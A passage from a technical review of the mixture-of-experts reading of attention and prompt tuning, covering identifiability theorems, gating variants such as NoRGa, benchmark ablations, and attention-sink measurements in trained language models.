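Le and colleagues first consider a prefix with independent keys and values. They prove that for every power $r$, the expected loss is at least of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the worst case. The loss raises distances to the power $r$, so this corresponds to a distance of about $n^{-1/(2r)}$. With $r = 10$, halving the distance would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much data. Because the bound holds for every $r$, the worst-case error shrinks more slowly than any negative power of $n$, and they note that it could shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$.

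| Rate | Examples for an error of 0.1 | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $1/\log n$ | About 22,000 | About $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

These figures ignore constants, which the theorems do not specify.

The proof rests on replacing one prompt expert with two. Take the earlier example of a prompt token with a score of 2 and a value of $(0,2)$, which changed a head output from $(0.755, 0.335)$ to $(0.454, 1.000)$. Give two new experts the same key as the original, lower both biases by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and shift their values in opposite directions by $(1,0)$:

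| Prompt expert | Score | Exponential | Gate weight | Value | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 7.389 | 0.399 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.799) |
| First half | 1.307 | 3.695 | 0.200 | (1, 2) | (0.200, 0.399) |
| Second half | 1.307 | 3.695 | 0.200 | (−1, 2) | (−0.200, 0.399) |

Subtracting $\log 2$ from a score halves its exponential, so the two experts together have the same weight as the original. The shifts in their values cancel, and the head output is still $(0.454, 1.000)$. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because the two experts always have the same key and so equal weights. Shifts of $(100, 0)$ and $(-100, 0)$ would also cancel.

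The published proof uses shifts of $\pm 1/n$ and weights slightly above one half. The difference between the two functions then shrinks faster than the Voronoi loss as $n$ grows. The proof concludes with Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that no method can reliably tell which of two prompts produced the data if both produce nearly the same data.

If the weights are exactly one half, the original prompt and the split one produce identical data, and both belong to the set of prompts that the theorem considers. In the worst case, the values therefore cannot be recovered with any amount of data, which is a stronger result than the theorem's slow recovery. Even with the right number of experts, a whole value vector could not be recovered in this set-up, because the data depend on $p_j^V$ only through the single number $C p_j^V$.

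The keys in the construction are exactly right, so it shows only that values are hard to recover, but Le and colleagues state the slow rate for both keys and values.

A trained prompt vector therefore need not correspond to a distinct expert. Together, the two halves always act as a single expert with the value $(0,2)$, even though their separate values might suggest that the prompt had learned two opposing functions. The data can determine only the pair's total weight and average value, so interpreting a group of prompt vectors by its combined contribution is safer than interpreting each vector by itself.

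### Tying the key to the value

In their original work on prefixes, Li and Liang did not train the keys and values directly. They trained a shorter vector for each prefix position and a small network that turned it into a key and a value, and discarded the network after training. They did this because direct training was unstable and gave slightly worse results. Le and colleagues argue that the method also has a statistical benefit, because the key and the value depend on the same parameters $p$:

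$$p^K = \sigma_1(p), \qquad p^V = \sigma_2(p)$$

The simplest case is $p^K = p^V = p$, as in a soft prompt. Splitting an expert now has a side effect. Shifting the two values by $\delta$ and $-\delta$ also shifts the keys, so the two experts no longer have equal weights for every input. Write $s$ for the original score, $v = Cp$ for the original value, $u = (B\delta)\cdot x$ for the change in the score and $c = C\delta$ for the change in the value. Together, the two halves contribute

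$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{s}\left[e^{u}(v+c) + e^{-u}(v-c)\right] = e^{s}\left(v \cosh u + c \sinh u\right) \approx e^{s}\left(v + \tfrac{1}{2}v u^2 + c u\right)$$

to the numerator of $g$. The original expert contributed $e^s v$. Since $u$ and $c$ are both proportional to $\delta$, the contribution changes in proportion to $\delta^2$. If $v = 2$ and $u = c = 0.2$, for example, the factor after $e^s$ rises from 2 to 2.080. Halving the shift reduces this change from 0.080 to 0.020.

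This explains the rates that Le and colleagues prove. With $n$ examples, the smallest detectable change in $g$ is about $n^{-1/2}$. When two fitted experts cover one true expert, their first-order effects on $g$ can cancel, so a shift of $\delta$ changes $g$ by about $\delta^2$ and the smallest detectable shift is about $n^{-1/4}$. When a single fitted expert covers a true one, the first-order effect remains and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Both rates hold up to logarithmic factors.

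The argument fails if some shift changes the value without affecting the score, so that $B\delta = 0$ but $C\delta \neq 0$. Then $u = 0$, and the two halves again behave exactly like the original. The theorem therefore needs $B$ to be invertible, an assumption it does not state and a typical head does not satisfy. In the original transformer, $B$ is $512 \times 512$, but the keys have only 64 components, so $B$ has rank at most 64 and at least 448 independent directions leave the score unchanged. The theorem concerns a single head. In a whole layer, the problem may disappear because the heads have different key matrices, and a shift that leaves one head's scores unchanged will usually affect another's.

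Le and colleagues prove the same rates for a version closer to Li and Liang's method:

$$p^K = \bar\sigma_1(W_1 p), \qquad p^V = \bar\sigma_2(W_2 p)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vectors $p$. The functions $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ act on each component separately and must meet two conditions. The first limits how abruptly the derivatives of an expert's contribution can change. The second requires $\bar\sigma_2$ to have a non-zero second derivative at the true parameters. According to Le and colleagues, tanh meets both conditions, but a linear function fails the second.

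This result has a problem, because this form of sharing often doesn't tie the keys to the values at all. Suppose a prefix has 20 positions and each $p$ has 512 components. The first $p$ can equal $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the second $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$, and so on. Each position then selects its own column of $W_1$ for the key and of $W_2$ for the value. Training can set these columns freely, so any 20 keys can accompany any 20 values within the range of $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$. Two fitted experts can again have the same key and opposite shifts in their values. The predictions stay the same while the Voronoi loss is positive, so the fast rate can't hold in general. The proof appears to miss this case because it omits the first-order changes in the value when it collects the terms of an expansion.

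The comparison also favors tying because the theorems that prove fast rates assume that a tied prompt produced the data. Under that assumption, restricting the search to tied prompts does not exclude the true prompt. In practice, the best prefix for a task may need a key and a value that no single vector can supply. Tying can make a prompt easier to identify but also make the best available prompt worse, and the theorems cover only the effect on identification.

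### The non-linear residual gate

*Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* proposes changing the gate instead. Its non-linear residual gate, or NoRGa, replaces the score $s$ of each prompt expert with

$$\hat s = s + \alpha\,\sigma(\tau s)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are two trained numbers. The scores of the content tokens stay the same. With tanh and $\alpha = \tau = 1$, a prompt score of 2 becomes 2.964, which raises the prompt share in the running example from 0.40 to 0.64. The formula keeps the original score $s$ as a separate term because gradients could become extremely small if the score passed only through $\sigma$.

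The paper proves a slow rate for the ordinary gate with experts of the form $(a \cdot X + b)^p$, working out the proof for $p = 1$. The proof again uses a split, this time shifting the constant $b$ by $\pm 1/n$. For the new gate, the paper proves rates of $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the experts and $\sigma$ are "algebraically independent". Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ would then require about $\epsilon^{-4}$ examples, whereas the paper estimates an exponential number for the ordinary gate.

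Algebraic independence is a condition on how the function $g$ responds to small changes in the parameters. The definition lists an expert's output and its first and second derivatives with respect to the expert's parameters, some of them multiplied by components of the input and by factors from the gate. No function in the list may be a linear combination of the others. Different kinds of parameter error then have distinct effects on the predictions and cannot cancel each other.

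Prefix experts do not meet this condition. A prefix expert returns $W_V p^V$ for every input. This output is linear in $p^V$, so its second derivatives with respect to $p^V$ are zero. Any list of functions that contains the zero function is linearly dependent, so the theorem does not apply.

Splitting an expert shows why this matters. NoRGa computes the new score from the key, so two experts with the same key still have the same new score. In the theorem's model, the bias is added outside $\sigma$, so lowering it by $\log 2$ still halves an expert's weight. Opposite shifts in the two experts' values then cancel as before. The new gate changes how a prompt expert's weight depends on the input, but the ambiguity comes from how the head combines the values, which the gate leaves unchanged.

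The theorem does cover prompt experts that are small neural networks of the input, such as $\varphi(a \cdot X + b)$ with the smooth nonlinear function GELU. Its examples also include powers $\varphi(z) = z^p$, but for $p = 1$ the expert is linear in its parameters and the split works again. NoRGa as implemented keeps the constant experts of an ordinary prefix instead of using such networks, so any gain in its accuracy must have another explanation, such as the wider range of gates available in training.

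### Quadratic and sigmoid gates

The same methods apply to attention without a prompt. Akbarian and colleagues study mixtures in which all the experts are unknown and the scores are quadratic in the input, as in an attention head. Estimation errors for linear experts may shrink as slowly as $1/\log^{\kappa} n$ for some positive constant $\kappa$, whereas those for experts that are nonlinear networks shrink at about $n^{-1/4}$. They propose active-attention to address the slow rate for linear experts.

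Akbarian and colleagues also compare a gate whose scores contain only a quadratic term and a constant to one whose scores also contain a linear term. With the linear term, the rate for estimating the gate's parameters gets worse as more fitted experts cover the same true expert, while without it the rate stays at about $n^{-1/4}$. They see this as support for the common practice of omitting biases when computing queries and keys, since such biases produce linear terms in the score.

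These theorems are further from real attention than the ones about prompts. In them, every expert has its own parameters and every score has its own matrix and constant, whereas an attention head uses the same three matrices for all its experts and scores. With shared parameters and exactly one expert per token, a head cannot split a token's expert into two with opposite shifts. The slow rate for linear experts therefore applies to a much more flexible model than a head.

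Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*, analyse a head that weights each token by a sigmoid of its score:

$$h_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}\, v_j$$

These weights don't have to sum to one, and each depends only on its own score. A prompt expert would add its weighted value to the head output without reducing the weight on the content, so the formula for the prompt share would no longer apply.

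The sigmoid also makes it harder to split an expert. With a softmax, lowering an expert's bias by $\log 2$ halves its exponential for every input, but no single change in the bias halves a sigmoid weight for every input. When the score is 0, the weight is 0.5, and the bias must fall by about 1.10 to halve it. When the score is 2, the weight is 0.881, and the bias must fall by about 2.24. An exact split is possible only if the expert's score is the same for every input.

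Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish two regimes. In the sparse regime, every true expert that several fitted experts cover has a constant score. In the dense regime, at least one of these scores depends on the input. They give the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ in the experts, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Experts | Regime | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear networks | Sparse | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
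| Nonlinear networks | Dense | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Polynomials | Sparse | Exponential | Exponential |
| Polynomials | Dense | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | Exponential |

The sigmoid has an advantage in only one of the four cases, but that case most resembles a standard head, whose experts are linear (polynomials of degree one) and whose scores vary with the input. The advantage is qualified because, in the dense regime, Yan and colleagues prove that a fitted model with surplus experts approaches the best model of that size, which may differ from the true one. The objection about shared matrices also applies, since the experts in their model have separate parameters.

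### From the theorems to real training

| In the theorems about prompts | In ordinary prompt training |
|---|---|
| A true prompt produced the data | The data come from a task, and no prompt may fit them exactly |
| The observer sees the noisy output of one head | Training uses the error of the final prediction, after many heads and layers |
| The examples are independent | Positions in the same text have many tokens in common |
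| The observer finds the exact least-squares solution | Gradient descent reduces a loss that is often not the squared error |
| Each prompt expert has a free bias | A prefix vector's score comes only from its key and the query |
| The number of examples grows without limit | The dataset has a fixed size |

The most serious gap in the argument is that slow recovery of a prompt doesn't imply worse performance. Le and colleagues infer from their slow recovery rate that prompts with separate keys and values will perform worse, but the original prompt and the split one lead to the same predictions on every input, including new ones, even though their vectors differ. Slow recovery could still matter indirectly, for instance if the ambiguity slowed gradient descent or allowed the values to grow very large, but that would need a separate argument.

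The exact split depends on the free bias. Without it, the exponentials of two prefix vectors with the original's key would sum to twice the original's. Halving each exponential would require a key that lowers the score by $\log 2$ for every query, and in general no such key exists. The proofs of the slow rate therefore do not carry over directly to an ordinary prefix.

A similar ambiguity can still arise when two vectors in a prefix always divide their combined weight in the same ratio. If the first vector always has three times the weight of the second, shifting the first vector's value by $\delta$ and the second's by $-3\delta$ leaves the head output unchanged. The ten-vector prefix that Petrov and colleagues trained for GPT-2 came close to having such fixed ratios, so the data would have determined its average value well but the ten separate values poorly.

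The theorems also cannot distinguish a statistical benefit of shared parameters from easier optimisation. Li and Liang introduced their small network to stabilise training, and such a network changes the path of gradient descent even when it can produce every possible prefix. Le and colleagues assume that the observer always finds the least-squares solution, so their analysis excludes such effects. Both explanations predict that a prefix trained through a network will be more accurate than one trained directly. Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of examples would help distinguish them only if the experimenters also checked that both methods reached similarly low training error.

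## Benchmark experiments on methods built from the equivalence

Researchers have used the mixture-of-experts interpretation to design or reinterpret at least five prompting methods, and the resulting methods do better in nearly every benchmark comparison. Their higher accuracy is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because a method can also do better if training finds a good solution more easily, a nonlinear function makes the prompt more flexible, or the prompt receives new information about the input. Researchers need ablations, which remove or replace one component of a method, to separate these explanations.

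### Independent and tied prefixes

In *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, Le and colleagues compared three kinds of prefix. An independent prefix has separate trained vectors for its keys and values, a single-vector prefix uses one trained vector for both, and a generated prefix gets both from Li and Liang's small network. The image tests used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters that cuts an image into 196 patches and treats each one as a token.

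On five datasets of similar-looking birds, flowers, dogs and cars, the independent prefix had a mean accuracy of 82.32% and the generated prefix 88.28%. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 88.54%. The single-vector prefix, which ties the key to the value without a network, scored 89.04%. The gain therefore does not depend on the generated prefix's network, which could have raised accuracy by making training more stable.

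Tying may still have helped by making training easier. The table also includes results that Le and colleagues list in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* for a linear classifier on the frozen model's output with no prompt.

| Dataset | Training images | No prompt | Independent prefix | Single-vector prefix | Generated prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 5,394 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
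| NABirds | 21,536 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 10,800 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 7,329 | 51.3 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 79.3 |

On three of the five datasets, the independent prefix was at most 0.6 points better than no prompt. Yet an independent prefix can reproduce any single-vector prefix by setting its keys equal to its values, so training missed a much better solution. Either gradient descent got stuck, or it found a prefix that fitted the training images but generalised badly. Accuracy on the training images would distinguish the two. The first is more likely because the results were so close to those with no prompt, and it is the case that the theorems exclude.

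A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the pattern across datasets either. The difference between independent and tied prefixes is largest on Stanford Cars, where the frozen model's features are least suited to the task. It is smallest on Oxford Flowers, which has the fewest images, although accuracy there was already close to 98%.

The experiments with language models gave similar results. When GPT-2 Medium described tables in words, a generated prefix raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference texts) from 68.0 to 69.9 on the E2E dataset and from 53.5 to 54.5 on WebNLG. When BART-Large summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset, ROUGE-1, another overlap measure, rose from 36.86 to 42.62, compared with 45.14 for full fine-tuning. XSUM is by far the largest of the three datasets, with 225,000 examples, and it shows the largest gain. The models and measures differ,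 so this is only weak evidence, but if slow recovery from scarce data explained the gains, they should be larger on the smaller datasets.

The prefix lengths used in the image tests favoured the tied prefixes. Le and colleagues took the number of prefix vectors from earlier work on visual prompt tuning (VPT), whose prompts use one vector for both key and value, so these lengths were the best ones for a tied prompt.

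### A nonlinear gate for continual learning

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks without access to the data from earlier ones. HiDe-Prompt, the baseline for NoRGa, trains a separate prefix for each task. At test time, a small classifier predicts the task from the unprompted model's output, and the model then runs again with that task's prefix. NoRGa changes only the gate, adding a nonlinear term to each prefix expert's score. The two added parameters, $\alpha$ and $\tau$, are trained on the first task and then frozen.

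*Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* reports accuracy after the last task, averaged over all tasks. The results below are for a ViT-B/16 trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K. In the last two columns, the system is told which task each test image belongs to.

| Benchmark | HiDe-Prompt | NoRGa | HiDe-Prompt, task known | NoRGa, task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 92.61 | 94.48 | 97.87 | 98.63 |
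| Split ImageNet-R | 75.06 | 75.40 | | |
| Split CUB-200 | 86.56 | 90.90 | 97.57 | 97.89 |
| 5-Datasets | 93.83 | 94.16 | | |

The gain on ImageNet-R is smaller than the reported variation between runs, but it reaches 3.66 points with a model trained by DINO, which needs no labels. NoRGa had the higher final accuracy in all 14 combinations of benchmark and pre-trained model.

The columns with known tasks raise a problem for the paper's explanation. The paper argues that NoRGa improves prediction within each task by estimating the prompt better. On CUB-200, with 200 bird species split into ten tasks, accuracy within tasks rose by only 0.32 points, while overall accuracy rose by 4.34. The classifier that predicts the task uses unprompted output, which NoRGa doesn't change. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the final output layer, which has to separate species learned in different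 tasks, a problem the theory of prompt estimation doesn't address.

In the ablations, tanh, sigmoid and GELU worked about equally well as the nonlinear function, with 90.87%, 90.90% and 90.74% on CUB-200. Fixing $\alpha$ and $\tau$ at 1 still gave 90.32%, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the extra term itself. Extra flexibility elsewhere in the model helped much less. Replacing the prefixes with adapters, which also contain a nonlinear function, gave 87.10%, and LoRA gave 87.37%.

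The paper lacks the most needed ablation, which would replace $\sigma$ with a linear function. For scores $s$ near zero and $\alpha = \tau = 1$, the new score is about $2s$ with tanh, $1.5s$ with GELU, and $1.25s + 0.5$ with the sigmoid. All three make the score respond more strongly to a change in the prefix key, much as a higher learning rate for the keys would. With $\sigma(z) = z$, the new score would be exactly $2s$. If that version matched NoRGa, the gain would not come from nonlinearity.

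The paper also shows that NoRGa had a lower validation loss than HiDe-Prompt throughout training on the first CUB-200 task, and presents this as support for the theory. But the curve plots loss over training time with a fixed number of images, so faster optimisation would produce the same curve.

### Prompts computed from the image

VAPT is the method that Le and colleagues propose in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* to replace constant prompt experts with ones that depend on the image. In each layer, a small convolution first blends every patch with its neighbours, giving vectors $x_k^{\text{conv}}$. With trained averaging weights $\beta_{jk}$ and a network of two matrices, prompt vector $j$ is

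$$p_j(X) = W^{(2)}\, \sigma\Big( W^{(1)} \sum_k \beta_{jk}\, x_k^{\text{conv}} \Big)$$

All layers share the same two matrices, so VAPT has fewer trained parameters than VPT, averaging 0.36% of the model compared with 0.73%. It adds at most 0.6% to the computation.

VAPT was more accurate than VPT on 23 of 24 image tasks. The mean rose only from 89.11% to 89.58% on the five fine-grained datasets, but from 69.43% to 72.91% on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training images each. Ablations on VTAB-1K show where the second gain comes from:

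| Prompt | Mean accuracy on VTAB-1K |
|---|---|
| Constant (VPT) | 69.43 |
| Average of patches, no network | 71.17 |
| VAPT without the convolution | 71.94 |
| VAPT with a linear network | 72.64 |
| Full VAPT | 72.91 |

Removing the nonlinear function loses only 0.27 of the 3.48 points, so nonlinearity explains little here. Half of the gain is present when the prompt is only a weighted average of blended patches. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments for the claim, drawn from the mixture reading, that constant experts are a handicap. A useful further control would be to feed the shared network a trained constant instead of the image, which would separate the effect of the input from the effect of sharing parameters across layers.

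The most striking result comes from Le and colleagues' training on fractions of the Stanford Dogs dataset. They used proportionally more epochs for the smaller sets so that the model always processed the same total number of images.

| Share of the training data | VPT | VAPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 60.1 |
| 10% | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 90.9 |
| 100% | 90.2 | 91.7 |

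They offer this as confirmation of their theory of sample efficiency, but the theory gives no reason to expect the difference. They prove recovery rates for VAPT, but *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* had already proved the same rates for prompts that use one vector as both key and value, as VPT's do.

The 3.6% figure also looks like a training failure. One per cent of the data is about one image for each of the 120 breeds, and random guessing would score 0.8%. VPT trains a classifier along with the prompt, and a linear classifier on the frozen model's features reaches 86.2% with the full dataset. With those features, even one image per breed should give much more than 3.6%. From 10% of the data upwards, the difference is between 1.5 and 4.7 points, which is a fairer measure of what VAPT adds.

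Another large gap between VPT and VAPT is similarly weak evidence against constant prompts. With a ViT-B/16 trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, VPT averaged 36.02% on the seven VTAB-1K tasks with ordinary photographs and VAPT averaged 59.23%. But E2VPT, an earlier method whose prompts are also constant, reached 59.52% on the same tasks. On the other two groups of tasks, E2VPT was about 3 points behind VAPT and far ahead of VPT. Constant prompts therefore can't be the cause of most of VPT's shortfall with this model.

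Other researchers arrived at input-dependent prompts without treating attention as a mixture of experts. Learning to Prompt, a 2022 method for continual learning, runs the image through the model once and uses the output to choose prompts from a pool. Visual Instance-Aware Prompt Tuning, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), generates prompts from each image because images within a dataset vary so much. In Le and colleagues' comparison, it averages 73.70% on VTAB-1K, slightly more than VAPT, with nearly twice as many trained parameters. Le and colleagues say that they aimed to understand expressive prompt experts more than to get the highest score, and that VAPT's simple form lets them prove theorems about it. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but the benchmark scores don't favour the mixture reading over other ways of arriving at input-dependent prompts.

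### Prompts with their own softmax

LLaMA-Adapter, a method for teaching a language model to follow instructions, introduced zero-initialised attention before anyone had described it as a mixture of experts. Diep, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *On Zero-Initialized Attention*, supplied that description afterwards. The method applies one softmax to the content tokens and another to the prompt, then multiplies the prompt's part by a learned factor. In the notation used for the prompt share, the head output is

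$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \tanh(\alpha)\, m_i$$

Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves as if it had no prompt. The content tokens keep their full weight however large $\tanh(\alpha)$ becomes, and adding more text no longer dilutes the prompt. If $\tanh(\alpha) = 0.4$ in the running example, the prompt token with the value $(0,2)$ moves the output from $(0.755, 0.335)$ to $(0.755, 1.135)$. With an ordinary softmax and a prompt share of 0.40, the output was $(0.454, 1.000)$.

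This is a looser kind of mixture, because the weights sum to $1 + \tanh(\alpha)$ instead of one, and the prompt's weights are negative if $\alpha$ is. The factor $\tanh(\alpha)$ is the same at every position, so the prompt's total weight can no longer vary with the query. The query still affects how that total is divided among the prompt tokens. If there is only one prompt token, it adds the same vector at every position.

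Diep and colleagues trained prompts of ten vectors in nearly all layers of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, using the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers. They averaged the accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Prompt | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, random initialisation | 49.06 | 59.12 |
| Zero-initialised attention | 52.83 | 59.70 |
| Zero-initialised attention, prompt from a small network | 53.28 | 61.67 |

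The first two rows differ in whether prompt and content share a softmax, whether the prompt has a learned factor, and whether it starts with no effect. Two further versions would help separate these differences. One would keep the separate softmaxes but start with a large factor. The other would keep the shared softmax but add a learned bias to the prompt's scores, starting low enough that the prompt's share of the weight is almost zero. If the second version did as well as zero-initialised attention, starting the prompt with almost no effect would explain the gain, and it would not matter whether prompt and content compete for weight.

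The theory again predicts no difference between these rows, because the ordinary prompt in this experiment also uses one vector for key and value and so has the same proven rates. An advantage in sample efficiency should also shrink with more data, but this one did not shrink noticeably. On the ARC science questions, LLaMA-7B with zero-initialised attention was 2.16 points ahead when trained on half of Alpaca and 2.05 ahead when trained on all of it.

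Diep and colleagues also state that their best 13B model beats full fine-tuning by 8.28 points, but they compare it with a fully fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. That model scored 53.39, almost the same as the 7B model with a prompt from a small network.

Cross Visual Prompt Tuning, by Huang and colleagues (2024), makes a similar change to vision transformers for a different reason. In VPT, a large number of prompt tokens takes weight away from the attention that image patches pay to each other. Huang and colleagues therefore leave self-attention unchanged and add a separate cross-attention step, in which the patches supply the queries and the prompt supplies the keys and values. This step reuses the frozen self-attention weights to avoid training many new parameters. They report an average on VTAB-1K more than 4 points above that of VPT, with prompt vectors that do not depend on the image. VAPT gained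 about as much by making the prompt vectors depend on the image. PrefixMemory-Tuning also moves the prompt out of the shared softmax. For all three methods, the formula for the prompt share is enough to motivate the change, and one can derive it without the mixture-of-experts interpretation.

### Using only some of the prompt experts

Using a single prompt for all tasks saves memory in continual learning, but training on each new task overwrites what the prompt learned before. *One-Prompt Strikes Back* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SMoPE, which borrows top-k gating from sparse mixture-of-experts layers. All tasks share one prefix, but each input activates only the $K$ prefix experts with the highest scores. Training updates only those experts, so tasks that use different experts interfere less with each other. Of the methods here, SMoPE draws most on the mixture-of-experts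 interpretation, and it shares the aim of Jacobs and colleagues (1991) to reduce interference.

Ordinary top-k gating needs one score per expert, but a prefix expert has a different score at each position. SMoPE averages them. Because a prefix expert's score is linear in the query token's vector, the average score equals the score of the average vector $\bar x$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_j \cdot x_i = u_j \cdot \bar x, \qquad \bar x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

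With 196 patches, the layer computes one score per prefix expert instead of 196. It uses that score at every position, in the same softmax as the content tokens, so it can no longer select different prefix experts for different patches. An expert that is highly relevant to only a few patches can therefore receive less weight. For example, if its scores at two positions are 3 and −1, their exponentials average 10.2, but the exponential of the average score is only 2.7.

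During training, SMoPE also penalises frequently chosen experts to encourage the use of others, in a way meant to protect experts that hold knowledge from earlier tasks. It also adds a loss that uses the prefix keys as a memory of past tasks, to help experts specialise.

Le and colleagues report that SMoPE clearly outperforms methods with a separate prompt for each task, and matches or exceeds the best existing results with far fewer trained parameters and up to 50% less computation. It needs less computation because it chooses its experts within each layer during a single run, whereas methods such as HiDe-Prompt run the whole model once to choose a prompt and again to use it.

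The accuracy is harder to attribute, since the shared prefix, sparse selection, the penalty and the additional loss all contribute to it. The relevant comparison for the mixture interpretation is between a small $K$ and a $K$ equal to the total number of experts, with everything else unchanged. Better estimation of the prompt cannot explain the accuracy, because Le and colleagues prove only that SMoPE needs no more data than an ordinary prefix, and that both need at most about $\epsilon^{-4}$ examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$. *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* had estimated that ordinary prefixes need an exponential number of examples, so the two results must rest on different assumptions.

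### The models behind the results

Minh Le, Huy Nguyen and Nhat Ho co-wrote all five papers that apply the mixture reading, so the evidence comes largely from one group, which also chose the baselines. Most of it comes from a single vision model, ViT-B/16. The language models tested are GPT-2 Medium and BART-Large, both from 2019, and the first LLaMA models, from 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

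It is unclear whether the gains carry over to larger models. On the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset, VAPT still outperformed VPT with the larger ViT-Large and ViT-Huge, by up to 1.3 points. But the gain from zero-initialised attention fell from 3.77 points with LLaMA-7B to 0.58 with LLaMA-13B. Diep and colleagues suggest that the larger model generalises well even from a randomly initialised prompt.

All of these experiments also use trained vectors, most of them inserted directly into the attention layers. Someone who writes a text prompt cannot tie its keys to its values, change its gate or give it a separate softmax. The weight a text prompt receives depends on the scores the model's attention heads have learned to assign.

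## Measurements of attention in trained language models

In trained language models, the most common attention sink is the first token in the sequence, which often receives about half of the attention weight or more. Its value vector is unusually short, so this weight adds little to the head's output. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to how much a token, in the prompt or elsewhere, influences the output.

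### How much weight the first token takes

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that on ordinary web text, the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended token in 76% of the combinations of head and query. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ran 170 prompts through the three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8:

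| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

With a typical prompt, almost 80% of all attention in the largest model went to the first token, leaving about 20% for the instructions, examples and question. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured a share of 46.7% in the standard 15-billion-parameter model they trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*.

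The sink depends more on position than on the word. Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence marker, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that a sink forms at the first position within two transformer blocks even without the marker. It also found that a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was blocked from attending to earlier positions. This fits the causal mask, which leaves the first position with a single expert. The sink also depends on training. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place and then left it out, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

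The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can return almost nothing only by putting its weight on a value vector close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head changes a token's representation a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

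They also argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing the tokens' information so much that the tokens become hard to tell apart. If so, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama results agree with the first prediction. To test the second, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on different text lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many at greater lengths.

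### Weight multiplied by the length of the value

Because the head output is a weighted average, its length has an upper bound:

$$\lVert h_i \rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to explain why attending mainly to tokens with short values leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

The idea of measuring both factors together comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, after the output projection:

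$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

In mixture-of-experts terms, this is the gate weight times the size of the token expert's output. Including $W_O$ avoids the ambiguity in $W_V x_j$.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an early language model without a causal mask, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input format puts a separator marker after each paragraph, and earlier work had found that these markers receive very large weights. The markers nevertheless contributed little, because the heads that gave a separator more weight tended to produce a shorter vector from it. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had short vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length), but their weights were almost unrelated to frequency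 (0.06).

More recent models show the same pattern at the first token. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared value lengths in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with one to seven billion parameters. The median length of the first token's value was 0.05 to 0.30 times the length of a typical value in the same head.

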